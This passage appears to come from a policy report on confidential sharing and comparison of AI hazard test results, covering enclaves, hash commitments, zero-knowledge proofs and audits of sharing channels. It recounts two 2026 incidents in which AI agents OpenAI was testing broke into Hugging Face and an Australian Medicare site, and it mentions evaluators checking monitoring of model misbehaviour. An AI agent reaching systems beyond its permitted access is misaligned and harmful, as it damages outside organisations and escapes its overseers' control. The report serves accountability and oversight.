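When the work is concentrated in one organization, its mistakes are harder to notice and its independence matters more. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. If one tester compares several companies' models, one company's veto could deprive everyone of the comparison.

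### A reference model as an anchor

Two organizations can compare results without sharing their tests if each also tests the same third model. An open-weight model is best because both can download an identical copy and no company can change it later.

Suppose 20 in 100 people finish A's task with the reference model and 30 finish it with A's own model. For B's task, the numbers are 40 and 45. B's model has the higher score, but it is only 5 points ahead of the reference model, while A's is 10 points ahead. This suggests that much of B's score came from its easier task. A and B only have to reveal how the reference model, which is public, did on their tasks.

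Using a reference model as an anchor is expensive and imprecise in laboratory trials. Each developer has to recruit another 100 people, and the margins of error are about 12 points for A and 14 for B, so neither model is clearly ahead of the reference. In automated tests, a developer can ask the reference model thousands of questions for little more than the cost of computing.

An anchor also requires a reference model that is about equally suited to both tests. If the reference model reads images badly and only A's task involves photographs of laboratory equipment, the comparison will exaggerate the lead of A's model. An anchor cannot show that any of the models is dangerous. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with older Gemini models, so readers could see progress on each chemical and biological test but not how close the model was to a human expert.

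| Method | What it makes comparable | What it reveals | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting template | The designs of two tests | The design, but not the questions | Writing time, and someone to check the withheld parts |
| Private test set | Scores on the same questions | The questions, to any developer whose servers process them | New questions to replace exposed ones |
| Single tester | The task, scoring and comparison group | Every model's results, to one organization | Months of work, and mistakes that affect every result |
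| Reference model | Each model's lead over a common point | Scores of a public model | An extra group or test run |

### Committing to a result before disclosing it

These methods all rely on the developers to report honestly. B already knows A's scores, so it could choose a scoring rule afterwards that makes its own model look safer. A hash commitment makes this harder.

B could use a hash function, a public calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single character in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string or to recover a file from its string.

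1. Before the trial, B writes down its task version, its scoring rule and which participants it will count.
2. It adds a long random number to the file and calculates the hash.
3. It sends the hash to A and CAISI, which note the date.
4. After the trial, it gives the file to whichever of them it wants to convince.
5. The recipient calculates the hash again. If the two strings match, B has not changed its plan.

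B can then commit to its result in the same way before it sees the result of CAISI's test of its model. The hash must include the random number because, with 100 people in each group, there are only 10,201 possible pairs of scores. Without it, a recipient could quickly hash every pair and find the match.

A cryptographic commitment takes almost no effort to make and reveals only that a file exists. It doesn't prove that the file's contents are true. B could also commit to several plans and later disclose the most flattering one, so it should send the same numbered commitment to both recipients. B could still refuse to open the file if the result is embarrassing, but CAISI's agreement could require B to open it.

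Hong and colleagues used related precautions in public. They registered the trial's main measure before the trial began. They assigned people to groups using random numbers that NIST published at times they had named in advance, so nobody could repeat the draw until it gave a convenient result. After the trial, but before they knew who had been in which group, they lowered the pass mark for one task to a fifth of the original, and they reported the change in the paper.

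### Running a secret test on a secret model

A commitment lets B prove something about its test after disclosing the test. If neither side can disclose its material, the two sides can use a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is hardware that runs a computation so that even the machine's operator cannot see or alter it. The enclave can also produce proof of which program it ran.

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to sign messages, and anyone can check a signature against the manufacturer's certificates.
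2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory. A cloud company that inspected the memory would see only scrambled data.
3. The system hashes each layer of software as it loads, and the chip signs the list of hashes. This signed list is an attestation.
4. The developer and the tester each check that the attestation is genuine and recent and that it matches the software they agreed on.
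5. The developer sends its model weights and the tester sends its questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides chose and shuts down, which destroys the temporary key.

The two sides may also want to hide parts of their own programs. OpenMined, a non-profit whose free software PySyft coordinates such tests, allows this if the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

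In 2024 OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and UK AISI, using the publicly available GPT-2 in place of a confidential model and five rows of a public set of biology questions in place of a hazardous test. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

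In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested a compressed version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with 500 questions from each of three public benchmarks. Their enclave used ordinary processors instead of the graphics chips (GPUs) that usually run AI models. It cost about 48 times as much as a GPU, because the processors alone cost 21.7 times as much and the enclave multiplied that by 2.2. It was also about 100 times slower. Compression lowered the share of general-knowledge questions answered correctly from 58.9 percent, for the full version on the GPU, to 51.4 percent.

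Schnabl and colleagues expect that an enclave on suitable GPUs could reduce the extra cost to about five times. Their design also publishes the attested result and lets users check that the model answering them is the one that passed the audit. This would help a regulator who suspects that A tested one version and released another.

The strongest pilot so far took place in 2026, when Google DeepMind let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model whose weights are secret. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced it on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unreleased questions from MLCommons, an industry group that builds benchmarks, on subjects including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards. Singapore AISI ran a separate test with its own questions.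 Neither tester could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

The model ran on a single Nvidia H100, a chip with built-in support for enclaves. In their technical report, Trask and colleagues put the loss of computing speed at under 5 percent, but that figure comes from Nvidia, not the pilot. The report shows that the procedure works but doesn't include the model's scores.

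Their report acknowledges that some of Google's code used private components that the testers could not inspect, which AVERI accepted, and that Google owned the cloud service and helped to verify the attestation. An enclave normally protects users unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together against them. Here the cloud company also owned the model under test, so the testers had to trust Google more than the phrase "double-blind" suggests. For a real weapons test, testers should insist on another company's cloud and verification service.

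Larger models are a further obstacle because the most capable ones need many chips at once, and the 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model. Trask and colleagues describe tests across many machines as the next step.

As with classified tests, A's engineers can't tell from an enclave score which answers to block. The tester can show them a few examples, but those questions are then no longer secret. In the 2026 pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted and read the model's answers. A tester who does the same with A's model will hold hazardous content and need somewhere safe to keep it.

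In March 2026 CAISI signed an agreement with OpenMined to study confidential testing, including cases where national security requires confidentiality, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The announcement describes research, not a service A could book. A and B should probably not count on having an enclave before their April releases, because the pilots suggest that legal and code review would take longer than the computation.

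### Proving a score without showing the model

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can convince someone that a statement about secret data is true without showing the data. The statement might be that the model the developer registered in January gets a certain score on a certain set of questions. Unlike an enclave, the proof doesn't depend on a chip maker keeping its keys safe.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for language models. The tester and the developer first agree on the model's general design and the scoring formula. The developer then commits to the weights, much as B committed to its plan. The tester chooses the questions only after that, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer runs the model and sends back the score with a proof that the committed weights produced it.

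The proof turns each step of the model's calculation into equations that hold only if the developer did the step correctly. The tester checks a small random sample of points, which would almost certainly expose a false step. In the experiments, checking took less than half a second. Producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times are for texts of 512 tokens and cover the main operations, not a complete test.

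Researchers are trying to prove results for much larger models. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a system that it describes as able to handle DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. But the method by Liang and colleagues has a more basic problem for hazardous tests. It hides the model from the tester but lets the developer see the questions, and A and B need to hide both. It also works only for scores that a formula can calculate from the model's output, so no such proof can show that 30 people finished a task in a laboratory.

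| Method | What it proves | Who sees the questions | Whom or what the parties trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | That nobody has changed a file since a certain date | Nobody, until the sender opens the file | The hash function |
| Enclave | That an agreed program produced the result | The tester | The chip maker, the cloud company and any code they couldn't inspect |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a registered model gets a certain score | The tester and the developer | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof |

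This winter, B can commit to its plan, both developers can fill in the same template, and CAISI can run one set of questions on both models and a reference model in January. The official in Tokyo would then have one fair comparison of the models' knowledge, along with two trials that she can interpret but not rank.

### Problems that remain

Two tests may concern different attackers. If A studies people with no training and B studies biology graduates, a score of 30 in 100 means different things, and no anchor or proof can convert one into the other. Hong and colleagues left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so their result doesn't apply to an attacker whose main difficulty is getting supplies. A developer should specify the attacker it is considering, and a recipient should avoid combining results about different attackers.

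Weak elicitation is harder to notice. In the same trial, 40 percent of the people with models never uploaded an image for analysis, although the models could have examined photographs of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. An enclave or a proof would certify a score from poor prompts as reliably as one from good prompts. A second team can check for weak elicitation by trying its own methods on a sample of the questions. If the score rises from 41 of 50 to 47, the original testers had underestimated the model.

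Leaked questions cause the opposite error, because a model that has trained on them will score too high. The tester can look for this by comparing the model's scores on the old questions and on reserve questions that no model has seen. If A's model correctly answers 45 of 50 old questions but only 33 of 50 reserve questions, it has probably seen some of the old set, provided the two sets are equally difficult. A reference model that finished training before the leak can help check their difficulty, since it should score about the same on both. The tester can then replace the old questions, but it must retest every earlier model to keep the scores comparable, and some of those models may no longer be available.

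## How confidential channels fail and how to check them

A channel can have a signed agreement, a secure mailbox and regular meetings while its members share almost nothing. Outsiders seldom notice, because they can't see how much is shared. The best evidence of how members stop sharing comes from a US program for sharing signs of cyberattacks, where a government auditor could count what members sent.

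### When members stop contributing

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, created Automated Indicator Sharing in 2016. According to SANS, a security training company, it lets companies and government bodies exchange threat indicators in a form that computers can read immediately.

In September 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG), whose office audits CISA, reported a steep decline in participation and sharing. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the program had 304 participants in 2020 and 135 in 2022, the fewest since 2017, and the number of indicators they shared fell by 93 percent. The number of participants fell by only 56 percent, so the average participant shared about 84 percent less.

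That average may hide the loss of one large contributor. CISA blamed part of the drop on a federal partner that had stopped sharing, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. The Washington Times (2024) reported that security concerns involving CISA had also contributed. The inspector general found that CISA had no strategy for recruiting or keeping organizations that supply data. The 2015 Act's antitrust exemption was in force throughout, so legal protection alone evidently doesn't keep organizations sharing.

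The inspector general's next audit covered 2023 and 2024. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) concluded that CISA had met the Act's requirements but, with the Act due to expire in days, had no final plan for using the system afterward.

For an AI channel, the equivalent signs are the number of items per member and the largest sender's share of the total. If the six members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange 60 items in a year, the average is a healthy-looking ten per member even if one company sent 50 of them.

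Silence is harder to interpret, because a member that sends nothing may have found nothing. An auditor can compare the channel with the public record. If members' system cards report four models that crossed a biological threshold in a year when the channel carried no capability findings, members are probably withholding findings from the channel. One remedy is to require each member to file a nil return, a short quarterly statement that it has nothing to send. A named person should sign it, since people are more reluctant to sign a false statement than to send nothing.

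### Warnings that get no reply or say too little

Suppose developer A sends twelve items in a year and gets one back. That may be fair if the other members do less testing. But if A never hears what happened to the items it sent, its researchers will probably stop sending them. Government channels are especially likely to leave senders without a reply, because an institute may need permission from another developer or a classifying agency before it can answer.

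The share of items that get a reply indicates whether the channel is working. Members could agree to answer every item by a set date with one of four standard replies: not affected, still testing, repaired, or unable to say. Even "unable to say" shows the sender that somebody has read the message.

A channel can grow without its warnings becoming more useful. DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA had reportedly increased the number of federal participants by more than 15 percent in 2019 and 2020, and the number of other participants by 13 percent, but had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information. The inspector general also recommended that CISA adopt a formal process for verifying its counts of indicators. A channel for AI findings would need the same check if it published totals.

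A recipient can test whether a message is too vague by trying to write down, within a day, what it will do in response. If developer A writes only that its model "may assist with biology," developer B can't identify anything to do. A first message like the one A sent in December at least lets B name a team to repeat the trial.

### How slowly news traveled in two incidents

In two incidents in 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got into other organizations' computers, and warnings were slow to reach the people they concerned. The causes of those delays could also hold up a test finding like A's, although neither incident was one.

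The first victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists what the two companies learned between 16 and 20 July.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned or disclosed what | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | The attack begins | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it publicly without knowing who was responsible; OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, unaware of its own role | 5 |
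| 19 July | OpenAI finds related activity in its own systems | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face again and realizes that both are investigating the same incident | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | 10 |
| 29 July | OpenAI names METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, as outside reviewers | 18 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the two reviewers publish reports | 46 |

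OpenAI contacted Hugging Face within about a day of finding the activity in its own systems, but most of the delay came earlier. An internal team had seen models reaching the open internet in late May, and an alert in June did not stop the tests, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Companies cannot share a warning under any agreement while it is held up inside one of them. An auditor should therefore measure the delay from when the first evidence appeared, not from when a manager recognized its importance.

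OpenAI (2026) said it had worked with external advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, since the early days of its response. The outside reviewers, METR and Redwood, joined later, and OpenAI did not mention them in its public notice until the update of 29 July. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were publicly asking OpenAI for details by 24 July, which suggests that those executives had not received them privately. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that some points remained undisclosed even after the reports of 26 August.

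The second incident involved a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Its dates are unusually well documented because a senator's request led the government to table almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* lists the dates in Australian time.

An OpenAI agent gained access to the site on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, told Australia's signals intelligence agency and took the site offline. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned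 of the incident on 19 September.

The news therefore took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI took 54 days to discover and record the incident and another 29 to decide to report it. The last nine days passed inside the Australian government. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery one day earlier, to 11 August.

OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts," according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Having just reviewed billions of runs, it may well have had many false leads to rule out. But Services Australia confirmed the weakness on its own system in only five days, including a weekend. A preliminary warning in mid-August, marked as unconfirmed, would have let it start almost a month earlier.

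Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized the delay and the use of a public mailbox. He also said investigators would look into why the government had not detected the breach itself, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Auditors found that Services Australia had reported 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. They found the delays by comparing two dates in the agency's files, so they could publish the result without revealing anything sensitive about the breaches.

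Three inexpensive measures would shorten such delays. Each member can keep a named contact who is reachable at any hour. The agreement can set a short deadline for a first, unconfirmed warning and a longer one for the full account. The organization running the channel can occasionally send a harmless test message and record how long each member takes to answer, which would have exposed the slow inbox before it received a real warning.

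### Leaks

A leak may never come to light, so the absence of known leaks is weak evidence that a channel is secure. The people who hold a finding are easier to count. If each holder independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 5 percent with five holders and about 18 percent with 20.

A sender can use its misuse monitoring to watch for its own prompts. It can also give each recipient a slightly different copy, for instance with two harmless questions in a different order, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its recipient. This works poorly if the leaker rewrites the material first.

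Anyone who inspects a channel becomes another possible source of leaks. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and attackers later probed METR's public systems. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information in either case. Inspectors, like government testers, should therefore read hazardous files on the developer's machines.

### Members against outsiders

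A channel can also help its members while harming everyone else. One sign is that several members refuse the same customer within a few days of each other. Another is that a company outside the group is still exposed to a weakness that members fixed long ago.

Suppose the six members of the Frontier Model Forum fix a shared flaw in January, and a small developer learns of it in June from an attacker. The five-month gap may be innocent if, for example, the members had no trusted contact at the small company. But if this keeps happening, members are either neglecting outsiders or using the delay to their advantage. The forum could prevent both by publishing its conditions for joining and setting a deadline for telling outsiders about any repaired flaw.

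An outside auditor could also read a sample of messages and look for customers' names or proposals to act together. The exchange about copying by Chinese developers is a good place to start because its participants have mixed motives.

### Faults that secrecy hides

Confidentiality can hide the mistakes of the people who ask for it. Information Age reports that on 18 September, three days after the Medicare site went offline, Services Australia's security chief texted that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to make anything public about the breach "without mutual agreement." He may have had good reasons, because investigators were still checking the logs and other agencies' systems might also have been affected. But publicity would also have embarrassed his agency, which hadn't noticed the intrusion. Someone outside both organizations should decide when the reasons for secrecy no longer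 apply.

Developers also redact material for reasons unrelated to weapons. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers advance faster.

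That may be a legitimate concern, and some information that speeds up a rival also makes the world more dangerous. Readers still can't judge each cut for themselves. They know the cuts matter because METR had the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A similar table would suit hazardous findings. For example, it could show, without naming the task, that a conclusion rests on withheld transcripts.

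A redaction with no stated category is a warning sign, as is a conclusion with none of its supporting evidence. A useful remedy is to let the reviewer choose what to say about a redaction, subject only to a check that the description is not itself hazardous.

### Who can look inside

Members of Congress can see classified material without a clearance investigation, although their staff need clearances. Members can summon witnesses and demand records, but they usually can't repeat secrets in public and seldom have time to count messages. In September, the House science committee held a briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face on loss-of-control incidents, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A briefing can reveal a problem, but Congress would need regular figures to tell whether things are improving.

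Inspectors general are better suited to that work. The 2015 Act requires several of them to report jointly to Congress every two years on how agencies share cyber threat information, according to HSToday's *OIG*. The intelligence community inspector general's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* covers 2023 and 2024 in an unclassified summary. The Commerce Department's inspector general could similarly audit CAISI's exchanges with developers, but has no general power to audit the Frontier Model Forum, which is private. Congress could require such an audit, or the forum could invite one.

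State attorneys general can also investigate particular companies. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that attorneys general obtained commitments from OpenAI during its restructuring that cover safety decisions like those behind the Hugging Face incident. Attorneys general might use those commitments to ask when the company learned of a danger and whom it told. Such an investigation would help after a serious failure but would be too slow and adversarial for routine checks.

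### Whether the embedded evaluators have started

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. By early December, Anthropic had largely kept this promise with one evaluator, while OpenAI had signed narrower agreements.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require redactions in defined categories. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic decides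 what falls into those categories.

Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers of rights, with METR in the top tier. SecureBio, the non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish, though Anthropic said it would consider expanding those rights afterwards. The evaluator closest to a finding like developer A's therefore has the least freedom to discuss it. Some control over a biological report is reasonable, but requiring SecureBio to remove hazardous details would provide it without letting Anthropic block the conclusion.

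OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks their access falls well short of an employee's. They can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. METR will study misbehavior in one large training run. Apollo will have a team of six for four months, and can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

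The announced work at OpenAI concerns whether models behave as intended and whether monitoring would catch them if they didn't. None of the four is assigned to check how OpenAI handles hazardous findings about weapons or whether it warns other companies. An evaluator could check both with modest access by comparing the dates in the company's test records with those of its messages.

Evaluators also rely on employees who feel free to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for violating its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but staff may become more cautious either way. Written permission to answer an evaluator's questions would remove some of their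 doubt about what they can say.

### The argument about public accountability

Critics fear that private arrangements will replace public ones. President Trump praised AI executives for "tremendous self-policing" as he introduced a voluntary accord. CNBC reports that critics compared this to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis. A company that can say it has informed its rivals, a government institute and an outside evaluator may face less pressure to inform anyone else.

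The companies also set most of the terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that on 5 October, weeks after endorsing editorial independence, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly to evaluate it, and the two companies also run a joint business group. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess.

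Defenders of private access can point to criticism that it made possible. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to, among other things, the size and wording of a staff survey. Few outsiders could have written that review without Anthropic's cooperation.

Private access can therefore support accountability while keeping the hazardous parts of a finding private, but it doesn't justify withholding the channel's basic statistics. A developer's critics need to know how many warnings it sent and how long it waited to send them, but not what is in its task sheet. If a channel's operators withhold those figures, they should have to explain why.

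### A checklist for any channel

The warning levels below are rough, untested suggestions. The third column continues the invented example, in which A's trial ended on 7 December, A warned B on 9 December, and B ran its own trial.

| Measure | Warning sign | Between A and B | What existing channels publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items shared per member each year | A fall two years running, or one member sends most items | One finding from A | The Frontier Model Forum publishes no counts; auditors published totals for Automated Indicator Sharing |
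| Days from finding to notice | More than 7 for a first warning | 2 | No AI channel; dates for the two 2026 incidents are public |
| Share of items that get a reply | Below 90 percent | Unknown until B's deadline passes | None |
| Share of items acted on | Below half, with no reasons given | One of one, since B ran a trial | None; the forum describes improvements without counts |
| People who hold each hazardous file | More than the sender approved | A's list of named staff at B | None |
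| Days until outsiders hear of a repaired flaw | More than 90 | Does not apply | None |
| Redactions with a stated reason | Any without one | A marks each layer as hazardous or commercial | METR describes the important redactions in its Anthropic report |

CAISI has given a total for its evaluations, but the total doesn't show how many warnings it passes on. UK AISI's published results don't show how many findings it has sent to developers or other governments either.

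Members could pad the item count. They could also inflate the proportion of items acted on by counting a meeting as action. An auditor should count each distinct problem as one item, and count it as acted on only if the recipient ran a test, changed a safeguard or recorded why neither was necessary.

An official who can get only one figure should ask for the median number of days from finding to notice. It can be calculated from two dates per finding, it can be shared without revealing anything about the hazard, and it is hard to improve without sending warnings sooner. An official who can get a second figure should ask for the longest delay of the year, because a channel that delivers nine jailbreaks in a day and one weapons-related finding in three months would still have a median of one day.
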